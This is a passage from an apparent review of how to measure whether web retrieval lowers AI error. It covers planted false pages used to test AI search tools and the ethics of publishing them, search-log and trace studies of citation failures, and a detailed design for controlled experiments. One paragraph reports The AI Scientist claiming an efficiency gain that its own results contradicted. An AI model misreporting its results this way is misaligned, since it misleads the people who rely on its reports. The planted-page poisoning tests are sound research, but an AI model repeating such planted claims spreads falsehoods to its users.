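Another reporter, Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider*, then published a rival article that named her as champion, but it didn't work. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that more pages discussed his own claim by then, including the BBC article in which he explained that it was false. Reporting on a planted page therefore makes the topic unsuitable for later tests. The same applies to the Cactus Gravity Protocol, now that a published paper lists its markers.

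### Why a path is not a benefit

A marker in an answer shows that content from a web page can reach that tool's answers, but not that the tool's ordinary answers depend on such content. The hypothetical retrieval tool and memory tool from the previous section could both pass a planted-page test, even though the memory tool would answer a question about a famous bridge from training.

These tests also can't show that retrieval lowers error. The planted claims are false, so a tool that repeats one as fact makes an error it would probably have avoided with search off. The 604 responses with a marker don't show that retrieval raises error in general, either. The researchers chose questions for which the web had no true answer, and they counted a marker even if the tool warned that it couldn't confirm the claim. As in laboratory tests with misleading pages, the effect on everyday accuracy depends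 on how often people's questions lead to such pages.

### The ethics of publishing false pages

A planted page can mislead people outside the experiment. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics and public safety, avoided impersonating real people, and deleted the pages they controlled within four weeks of each phase. They reported their findings to all ten companies and withheld the templates they used to write the pages.

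Some of the researchers' choices are still open to criticism. A few answers about whether AI will replace junior programmers contained details they had made up. Many people ask that question, while few will ever look up the Cactus Gravity Protocol. The travel articles described real places and were supposed to avoid safety claims, but the contrasting details included toxic gas at one destination and petroleum pollution above a health threshold at another. The researchers also paid a marketing service to publish pages about an invented imaging technique, and could only ask for those pages to be taken down.

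The bixonimania test had worse unintended effects, although Osmanovic Thunström had consulted doctors and patients and filled the preprints with jokes. One thanked the crew of the Starship Enterprise, and the text stated outright that the paper was made up. A peer-reviewed article still cited the disease as an emerging condition, which made it look more credible in later searches by AI tools.

Germain limited the harm by choosing a trivial subject and getting permission from the real reporters he named. Cloudflare avoided most of the problem by asking about the test domains themselves, so an accurate description of their contents did not require anyone to believe a false claim about the world.

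## Evidence from search logs and internal traces

Planting a page can show that a tool used it. A trace records a system's searches, the pages it opened and the text passed between its steps, so it can also show what the system retrieved but did not use. Outsiders seldom see a complete trace of a commercial tool, so they work with partial logs from the companies or study open-source agents, whose every step they can read.

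### Search logs from early 2025

An early study of commercial logs, *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025), used data from LMArena, a website where people ask two models the same question and compare the answers. About 3,600 people asked some 7,000 questions in March and April 2025. The researchers kept 13,929 answers from 11 models with search enabled: four versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, five of Perplexity's Sonar and two of Google's Gemini. OpenAI and Google have released several generations of models since then, so the figures describe older models.

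| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| No search logged | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| No citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Pages in the log (median) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Pages cited (median) | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Of all the answers, 15.6% had no logged search. This figure depends heavily on the mix of models, because Sonar almost always searched and supplied 45% of the answers. Weighting the three model families equally would raise it to about 20%.

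Strauss and colleagues were mainly interested in whether AI companies give websites enough credit. They calculated

attribution gap = pages in the log − pages cited

and described a large gap as exploitation of the web. (One of them, Tim O'Reilly, founded a publishing company.) The gap is a poor measure of hallucination, since a careful human researcher may well read ten pages and cite five. The 92% for Gemini may also be too high. The researchers counted links and numbered references in the text of each answer, whereas Google's developer interface supplies its citations in a separate map.

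### How a trimmed log misleads

GPT-4o had the smallest gap. It typically had two pages in its log and cited both, which would mean it used every page it read. Strauss and colleagues doubted this and suggested that OpenAI had removed the uncited pages from the log. If a log keeps only cited pages, very different behaviour can leave the same record. Here are five things a tool with such a log might do when someone asks about the Aldermere bridge.

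| What the tool did | Pages in the log | Links in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read two pages and cited both | 2 | 2 |
| Read nine pages and cited two | 2 | 2 |
| Read nine pages and cited none | 0 | 0 |
| Answered from memory without links | 0 | 0 |
| Answered from memory and wrote one link | 0 | 1 |

In a log like this, "no search logged" means only that the answer cited nothing. The GPT-4o totals are consistent with this, since 1,242 answers had an empty log and 1,309 had no citation.

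OpenAI's documentation gives some further support. The GPT-4o search models ran on Chat Completions, the older of OpenAI's two developer interfaces for search, which returns the cited URLs but no complete list of sources. According to the documentation, models on this interface always search before they answer. If that was already true in early 2025, the 24% doesn't measure skipped searches at all. In *Getting the real sources from API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reports that the ChatGPT website displayed more sources than the developer interface returned, though a single complaint is weak evidence.

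Agent Ecosystem Testing, a small independent project, offers a little evidence on the other side. It reports that the mini version of GPT-4o's search model skipped the search in two of three runs when asked about an unchanging fact. But the project notes that the interface doesn't show whether a search took place, so it must have inferred this from the output. The 34% for Gemini is easier to believe because Gemini's logs contained many pages that it didn't cite, so Google was evidently not trimming the logs down to the citations.

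Another clue is that 7% of GPT-4o's citations were missing from its log. Strauss and colleagues suggest that either OpenAI trimmed the log too severely or the model cited pages from memory. Both explanations fit, but the trimming would have to be somewhat erratic, because a log cut down to exactly the cited pages would have no missing citations. The model could also have copied a link from a page it read.

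Checking the missing links against an archive, as Rao and colleagues did, would help distinguish between these explanations. A working link would be little evidence that the model retrieved the page, because it could have reproduced the address from its training data.

### What newer logs record

There is no obvious replacement for the 2025 rates.

The closest recent measurement covers a different quantity, the share of cited pages that a model opens. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found that OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited. For the rest, it presumably relied on the text in the search results. A list of "pages visited" like the one from 2025 can't show this because it doesn't distinguish pages the model opened from pages that only appeared in the results.

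That study is mainly about overstatement. A judge model scored claims from 1 to 5 by how far their wording went beyond the evidence in the cited documents. Singha Roy and colleagues argue that reading too little of the sources contributes to the problem. Luna doesn't fit this explanation well, since its average scores of 1.66 to 1.95 on four sets of questions were among the lowest of the seven systems. Gemini Deep Research, which cited far more documents, averaged 3.05 to 3.27. Luna might do even better if it opened more pages, but comparing different systems can't show whether it would.

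OpenAI's newer interface, Responses, keeps a better record. It logs each search, each page the model opens and each phrase the model looks for within a page, though OpenAI warns that search entries usually, but not always, include the query. Some answers also draw on live feeds for sport, weather or finance, which appear in the list of sources under labels such as "oai-weather" instead of web addresses. An auditor who finds no web page matching a temperature should check for one of these labels before calling the temperature invented.

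### Testing each component against its own input

Open-source agents let researchers follow a claim from the web page to the finished report. In a study published in August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues did this for three highly ranked systems, MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q. They ran 20 research tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per component from each.

For each sentence, a judge model, GPT-5 mini, first looked for supporting passages in the text that the component had received. If the passages didn't fully support the sentence, it counted as a hallucination. If they did, the judge checked whether the component had relied on input that had no citation, dropped a citation that the input had, or kept only some of the citations it needed.

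| Sentences or extracts with an error | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter drafts | – | 61.6% | – |
| Final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Components that handled one document at a time made few errors, while those that combined documents usually made many. Part of this difference comes from the test, because an extract could fail only by leaving out context that changed its meaning, while a research note could fail in any of the four ways above. The components also used different models. AI-Q's research notes came from a small open model, and its final report came from the much stronger GPT-5.2.

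To check the judge, people labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, choosing from six labels. The judge chose the same label for 76% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches, was 0.62, where

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply that about 37% of the labels would have matched by chance. Agreement between the human annotators, before a third person settled disputes, was not much higher, with a kappa of 0.71. With only 50 sentences, the judge's true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 64% to 88%, so small differences between components mean little.

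### Where the errors in the final report began

Many faulty notes never reach the reader, so Hirsch and colleagues also worked backwards from sentences in the final report whose citations failed. If the component that assembled the report had introduced an error, they attributed the failure to it and stopped. Otherwise, they repeated the test on the component that had supplied the supporting text.

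In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began in the assembling component. In MS-Agent, 52.6% of the errors began in this component, and in TrajectoryKit all of them did. About 31% of AI-Q's final-report errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. The share of hallucinations was nearly the same among the errors that began in its assembling component.

The 84.7% figure probably overstates the share of errors that began in the assembling component. Suppose a research note contains an invented claim with a link, and the assembling component repeats the claim but drops the link. The procedure finds the missing link, attributes the error to the assembling component and stops before reaching the invented claim in the note. It identifies the last component to make a mistake, which helps a developer decide what to fix next, but a false claim may have originated in an earlier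 component.

Some errors did pass through the final step unchanged. In one AI-Q run, a search service returned a claim that tracking data from a US Space Force project would go into joint databases, although none of the pages it had retrieved said so. The research component repeated the claim in its note and attached links to real articles. The final report summarised the note accurately and kept the links. Someone who audited only the report would find that the linked articles didn't support the claim, and might blame the model that wrote the report, although the error was already in its input.

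Traces can also show that a fault is less serious than it looks. Only 28.5% of the sentences that needed a citation in MS-Agent's reports had adequate support, but the system sometimes cited its internal notes by code instead of the web pages behind them. Readers can't use such a citation, but the claim may still be well supported. In TrajectoryKit's reports the figure was 7.1%, and the cause was more serious. The reports often cited sources for invented statistics, and 95% of the errors in the final reports were hallucinations. They still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of report quality.

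### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One added an instruction not to use information without a citation. The other replaced the error-prone research notes given to the assembling component with extracts from the cited pages.

| | Sentences with adequate citations | Citations that support their sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| With the instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |
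| With extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |

Report quality barely changed. The gains of about five points in the first column are weak evidence of improvement, because each figure has a standard error of three to four points. If the runs were independent, a five-point gain would be only about one standard error of the difference. All the versions answered the same questions, so a paired comparison might give a firmer result, but the published figures don't include one.

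The breakdown of errors is better evidence that the instruction worked. Dropped citations fell from 48% to 13% of the assembling component's errors. The research component's share of final-report errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. That share would rise anyway as the assembling component made fewer errors, but removing later mistakes may also have revealed some earlier ones that they had hidden.

### Traces rebuilt from what products display

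In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to closed products. They couldn't get internal logs, so they reconstructed each agent's plans, searches and interim summaries from the steps its website displayed.

The table gives the share of all claims, including those in interim summaries, that failed in each way.

| Agent | No support in anything retrieved | Support only in a page it didn't cite |
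|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% |
| Salesforce (open source) | 10.6% | 21.4% |

A reader who follows the links would find that they don't support the claims in either column. The trace separates claims with no basis in the research (first column) from claims that had a basis but got the wrong link (second column). This works only if the trace is complete. If a tool's website hides a page that the agent read, a claim from that page is counted in the first column instead of the second. The judge had instructions to accept doubtful claims, which would make the figures in both columns too low. Grok's website hides all its planning steps, so the researchers couldn't score its plans.

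These rates aren't estimates for everyday questions, because 75 of the 100 tasks were the ones that had caused two other agents the most trouble. The researchers altered the other 25 so that no answer existed. The Salesforce agent correctly rejected 80% of these unanswerable questions, but it also failed to answer any of the 25 solvable questions with short answers. Gemini didn't reject any unanswerable questions in either of two runs.

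Zhan and colleagues also report that errors cascade. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that they linked to a later error occurred in the first third of the trace. That sounds high, but an early error has more steps after it to which it can be linked. If errors were spread evenly and we paired them at random, the earlier one would fall in the first third with probability

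1 − (2/3)² ≈ 56%

The timing alone is therefore weak evidence of a cascade. By a more direct measure, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps built on an earlier hallucination. Early mistakes can spread, as the Space Force example shows, but neither study establishes that most errors in finished reports begin this way.

### From open systems to closed products

Commercial agents such as Anthropic's research system divide up the work much as the open ones do. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, the closed products made unsupported claims at rates similar to the open product's. Commercial agents therefore probably also lose facts and citations when they combine many documents.

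The percentages don't carry over to other systems, even among open ones. Hallucinations made up about 31% of final-report errors in AI-Q and 95% in TrajectoryKit. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model's strength matters more than how the components are arranged, but they didn't test this by swapping models. The arrangement could still matter for citations, since Anthropic's separate citation agent, for example, could introduce errors at a step that AI-Q doesn't have.

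Openness is also a matter of degree. AI-Q's summaries of several pages came from Tavily, a commercial search service, and its reports came from a closed OpenAI model. The researchers could read all of these components' inputs and outputs but could not see what happened inside them. Part of the identification problem therefore remains even with a full trace, because researchers can confirm that a supporting passage reached the model but not that the model relied on it.

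### Proposals for fuller records

Strauss and colleagues want companies to provide a standard trace of every search, listing each page the tool retrieved and each page it cited, with a stable identifier and a score for the page's relevance to the question. An auditor could then look for highly relevant pages that the tool retrieved but didn't cite. Software for recording such traces already exists, including OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging what programs do. An identifier based only on the web address wouldn't be enough to check a claim, because the page may change. The trace would also need a dated copy of the text the model received, or a code computed from that text.

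Disclosing this would probably hurt providers more than recording it. Competitors could study how a company ranks pages, and publishers could use the logs to demand payment or support a lawsuit. Searches can also contain private details from a user's question. A rule based on the attribution gap would reward concealment, because a company that disclosed more would look worse than one that trimmed its log. Website owners could catch some omissions by comparing a tool's log with the visits recorded on their own servers, but not when the tool used a stored copy of the page.

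Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that a log of actions isn't enough. Their example is The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. It claimed to have made training more efficient, although its own results showed that training used more computation. The logs recorded what had run but not why the system called the result an improvement, and outside evaluators spent hours working out what had gone wrong.

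Their alternative is a graph that connects each claim to its sources through the reasoning between them, and marks whether each source supports or contradicts the claim. They propose four measures:

- coverage = claims with a complete path to a source ÷ all claims
- soundness = citations whose source supports the claim ÷ all citations
- contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the report discloses ÷ all such conflicts
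- audit effort = average minutes an expert needs to check a claim

The third measure, transparency, would be useful for the Aldermere bridge if one page gave 1931 and another gave 1934. A report that cited only the first page could have perfect coverage and soundness but would score zero for transparency.

Critics object that building and checking such graphs would make agents slower and more expensive. Rasheed and colleagues reply that automated checks take milliseconds per claim and that a short delay is less trouble than cleaning up after a false report. Their reply is plausible, but they illustrate the idea with a small worked example and don't measure the added time or expense in a working product. A harder problem is that a language model might write the graph. If it adds the reasoning after settling on the claim, the graph is just a more elaborate post-hoc citation. Links taken from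 the system's inputs and outputs would be more trustworthy than links the model supplies when asked.

Checking a report takes a long time even with a detailed trace. Zhan and colleagues' annotators needed 25 to 50 hours to go through 20 traces once, or 75 to 150 minutes per trace, while an agent can produce another report in minutes. Judge models could do most of the checking, but in the AI-Q test the judge disagreed with people on about one label in four.

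## How to evaluate retrieval as an architecture

To test whether retrieval itself lowers error, researchers have to control both the model and the documents it receives. Nobody seems to have run the full experiment, but several studies from 2026 contain parts of it, and a small team could probably afford the rest.

The quantity of interest is the change in the error rate when the same model answers the same questions with retrieval added and everything else unchanged. For a model m, a search engine r and a question q,

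effect(m, r, q) = P(error with retrieval) − P(error without retrieval)

A negative effect means fewer errors. The formula uses probabilities because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Averaging over a set of questions gives the effect for one model with one search engine. A claim about RAG in general needs an average over many models and search engines.

### Six conditions

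Search gives a model new information, but it also adds text to read and steps to work through. Separating the effects of these changes requires several test conditions.

| Condition | Compare it with | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | – | The starting error rate |
| Closed-book with equal computation | Closed-book | The benefit of extra computation alone |
| Live search | Closed-book with equal computation | The benefit of search beyond extra computation |
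| Documents known to contain the answer | Live search | How much better retrieval could add |
| Irrelevant documents of the same length | Closed-book with equal computation | The harm from reading useless text |
| Live search plus a citation check | Live search | The benefit of the check |

The most direct test of whether the model benefits from retrieved information is to compare its performance when the documents contain the answer with its performance when they are irrelevant, because the amount of text is the same in both cases.

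To match the computation used with retrieval, the closed-book model could write several answers and keep the most common one, a method called majority voting. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) reports a test of this method on a small Llama model. On most tasks, the gains from voting added to those from retrieval, but voting did not help on SimpleQA. Extra computation cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, so this control matters more for questions that need reasoning, such as HALLUHARD's legal questions.

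The irrelevant documents have to match the others in length because long inputs by themselves reduce performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that the performance of five models fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could find all the relevant information.

Live search can also leak the answers to the test. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict benchmark scores from descriptions of the benchmarks. When GPT-5 used its built-in web search, about 70% of the source papers became identifiable, so the study switched to a search tool that excluded them.

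Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) ran the closest existing experiment in *Retrieved but Not Read*. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. For nearly all of these facts, they gave seven model configurations the same ten search results, which always included a page with the current answer. In a smaller test, they asked three open models whether outdated claims about athletes' clubs were accurate.

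| Accepted the outdated claim | No documents | Ten search results | Correct page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

The first two columns show that Gemma made fewer errors with search and Qwen made more, but not why. The last column shows that Gemma's remaining errors came from not reaching the right page (it opened no page in any of its 14 failures), while Qwen often failed even when it had the right page. But every claim in this test was false, so a model that rejects everything would get a perfect score, which may explain why Qwen made only one error without documents. On a larger set with both true and false claims, search raised Qwen's accuracy from 58.4% to 85.4%.

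Putting a page in the prompt changes both the quality of retrieval and the order in which the model sees the question and the page. A model that searches sees the question first. In another part of the study, Walters and colleagues repeated the question after each page that a model opened, which corrected 41 of 157 failed checks. A stricter design would therefore deliver the chosen documents through the same search tool as the live results.

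The citation check would be a second step that compares each claim with its source and corrects or removes claims that lack support. Removing claims could easily make answers shorter and less useful, so the study also has to count how many the check removes.

### Several models, search engines and question types

The effect of search varies so much between models that a result for one model is weak evidence about RAG in general. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions about changing facts, with and without search. Search raised accuracy by 30.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro but by only 2.1 points, or three questions, for Gemma-4-31B.

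The average gain was 18.1 points, and the standard deviation between models was 8.5. If we treat the models as a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the average gain is

average gain ± t × standard deviation ÷ √(number of models)

where t is about 2.2 for 13 models and 4.3 for three. The interval runs from about 13 to 23 points with 13 models. With three models and the same average and spread, it would run from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39. Asking each of the three models thousands more questions would not narrow it much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the differences between models. The real models are not a random sample, and some of the spread is noise from having only 144 questions, so these intervals are rough.

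Changing the search tool also affects some models more than others. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was much less accurate with outside search tools than with its built-in one, while the open model Qwen3.8-27B did about equally well with two different tools. Walters and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, with OpenAI's search tool and their own. The model answered without opening a page in 53.6% of its searches with OpenAI's tool and 9.9% with theirs.

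An experiment with one search engine can't separate the model's ability from the engine's coverage, a limitation that *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges. *SAGE* (2026) has the opposite design, with three search methods and a single research agent. A study of RAG needs to run every model with every search engine.

The questions should include well-known facts, obscure facts, recent changes and questions with no available answer. Researchers can then report each type separately and weight the results by how often people ask such questions:

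overall effect = Σ (share of questions of each type × effect for that type)

Suppose search raises the error rate by 1 point on well-known facts but lowers it by 20 points on recent changes and 30 on obscure facts. If these categories make up 70%, 20% and 10% of questions, search lowers the overall error rate by 6.3 points. If they make up 95%, 4% and 1%, search lowers it by about 0.2 points.

Questions can also be so hard that a model fails nearly all of them in every condition, and then the test can't show whether retrieval helps. In *CAFE* (2026), for example, a small open model answered 4.4% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly before extra training and 7.7% after.

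### What to count

The study should record five outcomes: existence failures, support failures, factual errors, abstentions and useful correct answers. Factual error has to be the main outcome for the question about architecture. Citations would be a poor choice because only a model with search has links to copy. Existence and support failures are more informative when researchers compare one search condition with another.

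An error rate reported without the number of correct answers and abstentions can make a tool look better just because it answers fewer questions. The three results below are invented and use the same 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Wrong answers ÷ answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search off | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| Search on, cautious tool | 45 | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| Search on, better-informed tool | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% |

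Both tools with search cut the error rate from 30% to 10%, but the cautious one does it by declining half the questions, including 25 that it used to get right. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. One way to make this explicit is

score = right answers − λ × wrong answers

where λ is the number of right answers that a user would give up to avoid one wrong answer. At λ = 1, the cautious tool scores 40, the same as with search off. At λ = 3, it scores 30, against −20 with search off. Researchers should choose λ before they see the results, or report several values.

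Walters and colleagues exclude abstentions from their accuracy figures, but readers can add them back using the published counts. Each model judged about 445 claims, roughly half of them true.

| | Right, no search | Right, search | Wrong, no search | Wrong, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 184 | 387 | 153 | 45 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 104 | 361 | 90 | 24 |
| gemma-4-31b | 118 | 271 | 140 | 80 |
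| qwen3-8b | 129 | 303 | 92 | 52 |

With search, every model gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so extra caution can't explain the improvement. But the facts were chosen to favour search. Without search, the models were right on 46% to 58% of the claims they judged, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Long answers need a similar safeguard because, as Fan and colleagues note, a model can raise its accuracy by making fewer and less informative claims. Many studies therefore also measure how much an answer covers. Selvam and Ghosh's study of citations suggests a way to do this. Before any search took place, they listed two to eight facts that a good answer to each question should include. Counting how many of these an answer gets right would measure its usefulness.

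### How many answers the study needs

Suppose retrieval lowers the share of false claims from 10% to 7%. Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For two independent groups, the number of claims needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. With 10% and 7%, n is about 1,350.

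Claims from the same answer tend to fail together, so an extra claim from that answer adds less information than a claim from a new one. With m claims per answer and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of claims grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table uses ρ = 0.1.

| Claims per answer | Claims needed per condition | Answers needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
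| 5 | 1,890 | 380 |
| 10 | 2,570 | 257 |
| 20 | 3,920 | 196 |

The researchers need at least 135 answers, however many claims they check in each one. Claims from the same answer are clustered, and ignoring clustering can make the standard error much too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a test with related groups of questions where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by ignoring the grouping.

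Using the same questions in every condition reduces the number of questions needed, because some are hard whether or not the model can search. If results in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, the required sample falls by about half. Long answers contain different claims in each condition, so researchers have to pair results by question rather than by claim. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can estimate statistical power for correlated results by simulation.

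Human experts can rarely assess samples of this size, so studies of thousands of claims depend on judge models. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), for example, clinicians reviewed 40 dermatology cases without knowing which system had produced each answer, and gave an improved RAG system "numerically higher" marks. With so few cases, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so only a very large improvement would be detectable.

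### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge model's raw count can be too high or too low. Suppose it flags 11% of claims as unsupported. Its sensitivity is 0.85, meaning it flags 85% of the claims that really lack support. Its specificity is 0.95, meaning it passes 95% of those that have support. Then

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
= (0.11 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 7.5%

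Of 1,000 claims, 75 would lack support. The judge would flag about 64 of them and wrongly flag about 46 of the other 925, for a total of about 110 flagged claims.

The corrected rate is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from claims that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes account of this. Its approximate standard error is

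SE = √[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² · sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² · se(1 − se)/m₁ ] ÷ (se + sp − 1)

Here f is the flagged share of n claims, θ is the corrected rate, and se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity. People labelled m₀ claims as supported and m₁ as unsupported.

If the judge reads 1,500 independent claims and people label 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, the interval around 7.5% runs from about 2% to 13%. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's specificity, because supported claims are so common that a small error in specificity changes the result a lot. Labelling 1,000 supported claims instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 5% to 10%. At the speed of HALLUHARD's annotators, labelling all 1,100 claims would take roughly 90 hours.

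When claims come in clusters, researchers can estimate the interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, repeatedly resampled whole papers and redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time.

An imperfect judge also makes a real effect harder to detect. With the sensitivity and specificity above, if the true rate fell from 10% to 7%, the share of claims flagged would fall from 13% to 10.6%. Detecting that difference would take about 2,830 independent claims per condition, more than twice as many as with a perfect judge.

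The correction can make a comparison worse if the judge behaves differently in the two conditions. For instance, answers written with search may cite longer pages, in which the judge more often misses the supporting passage. Suppose this lowers its specificity from 0.95 to 0.90 when search is on. If the true rate fell from 10% to 7%, the share of claims flagged would rise from 13% to 15.3%. Researchers who corrected both figures using a specificity of 0.95 would report a rise from 10% to 12.8%.

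*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. The two models had answered the same test questions, but the judges were much better at spotting one model's mistakes than the other's. Sharing one set of human labels between the models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. A study of retrieval should therefore check the judge against human labels separately in each condition.

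Some judges are too weak for the formula to correct their results. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which the judge flagged no failures. The formula can't give a meaningful rate for such a batch, and only human checks can show how much the judge missed.

Choosing a different judge model or rewording its instructions can also change the result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Using several judges and several versions of the instructions would show how much the conclusion depends on these choices.

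### Repeated runs, product updates and preregistration

Asking each question several times reduces the noise from randomness in the model's output. Selvam and Ghosh estimated that this randomness accounted for 45% of the variance in the effects they measured from single answers. By that estimate, asking every question twice would cut the variance by about 22%, while doubling the number of independent questions would halve it. Adding questions is therefore a better use of a budget than repeating them, unless good questions are expensive to write.

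Setting the temperature to zero makes answers more repeatable, and Walters and colleagues did so where they could. Miller advises against it unless researchers want to study the model at that setting, because it changes the model's behaviour. For example, a question the model gets right 60% of the time can become one it always gets right.

A product can change partway through a study. If researchers run every question without search one week and with search the next, an update in between will look like an effect of search. Running all the conditions on the same days, in random order, avoids this. Repeating a fixed set of questions throughout the study can reveal an update.

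Researchers can distinguish an update from noise only if they know how much two sets of answers from an unchanged model differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this comparison as a null test and sets in advance how large a difference would matter. If the limit is three points, for example, researchers can call the product stable only when the whole confidence interval for the change lies within three points of zero. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough to show stability, because a small study will usually fail to find one.

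The correct answers change too. Hu and colleagues found that 86% of the errors in their answer keys occurred because the answer had since changed or the original page no longer supported it. Researchers should check the key again on the day they run the questions, or they may count an up-to-date answer as wrong.

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the results. The plan should state the main comparison and main outcome, the number of questions, the instructions for the models and the judge, and the rules for excluding data. Six conditions allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If nothing had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one comparison would look significant at the usual 5% level.

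Selvam and Ghosh declared one main test and 16 secondary tests in advance, which limited what they could claim from the results. The main test examined whether a page's layout affected its chance of being cited at all. It found a rise of 4.5 points, which was inconclusive because the study's 89 independent groups of questions gave 80% power only for effects of about 8.5 points or more. In a secondary test, a higher position in the results appeared to help (p = 0.035), but the p-value rose to 0.350 after correction for the number of tests.

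The wording of the instructions belongs in the plan because it can affect results as much as search does. Walters and colleagues asked the models to end their answers with a verdict line in a fixed format that a program could read. In a preregistered check without search, adding this instruction lowered Luna's rate of accepting false claims by 17.5 percentage points.

### How close existing studies come

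Besides the work by Walters and colleagues, two 2026 studies include several of the six conditions. Hu and colleagues gave some models documents containing the answer, then added outdated and off-topic pages. *CORTEX* (2026) reports a test of eight models with no documents, with one or several searches of a fixed collection, and with the right documents supplied.

| Accuracy | GPT-5.4 mini (Hu and colleagues) | Qwen3.8-27B (Hu and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 (*CORTEX*) |
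|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 35.4% | 16.7% | 47.2% |
| Live search | 58.3% | 40.3% | – |
| Documents with the answer | 70.8% | 70.1% | 96.1% |
| The same documents plus misleading pages | 55.6% | 61.8% | – |

The *CORTEX* figures are for questions that require linking two documents, and they aren't comparable with the others because the questions differ.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the main problem for leading models is reasoning over conflicting pages rather than finding the right ones. Their figures suggest this doesn't hold for every model. GPT-5.4 mini gained 12.5 points when it received the right documents instead of searching, but Qwen gained about 30, so better retrieval would help Qwen much more. Both models still got about 30% of the questions wrong when given only the right documents.

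None of the three studies appears to include a closed-book run with equal computation or a run with only irrelevant documents. They also grade short answers, so they can't show whether retrieval makes a long report more accurate. HALLUHARD covers long answers, but it tests only two models with search and has no conditions in which the experimenters choose the documents.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Hu and colleagues spent about $700, and Walters and colleagues graded more than 30,000 replies in a study that grew out of a master's dissertation. Testing five models with two search engines on four types of question, with 257 questions of each type, would need about 41,000 answers. That is a similar scale to the Walters study, although long answers cost more to write and check.

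### What each level of access allows

| Access | What researchers can change or see | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer product only | The questions and the dates | The product's error rate on those questions |
| Developer interface with a search switch | Search, reasoning effort and documents in the prompt | The effect of offering search to that model |
| Full traces | The pages and text that reached the model | Which step introduced an error |
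| Control of the model and the index | All six conditions | The effect of retrieval for the models, indexes and questions in the study |

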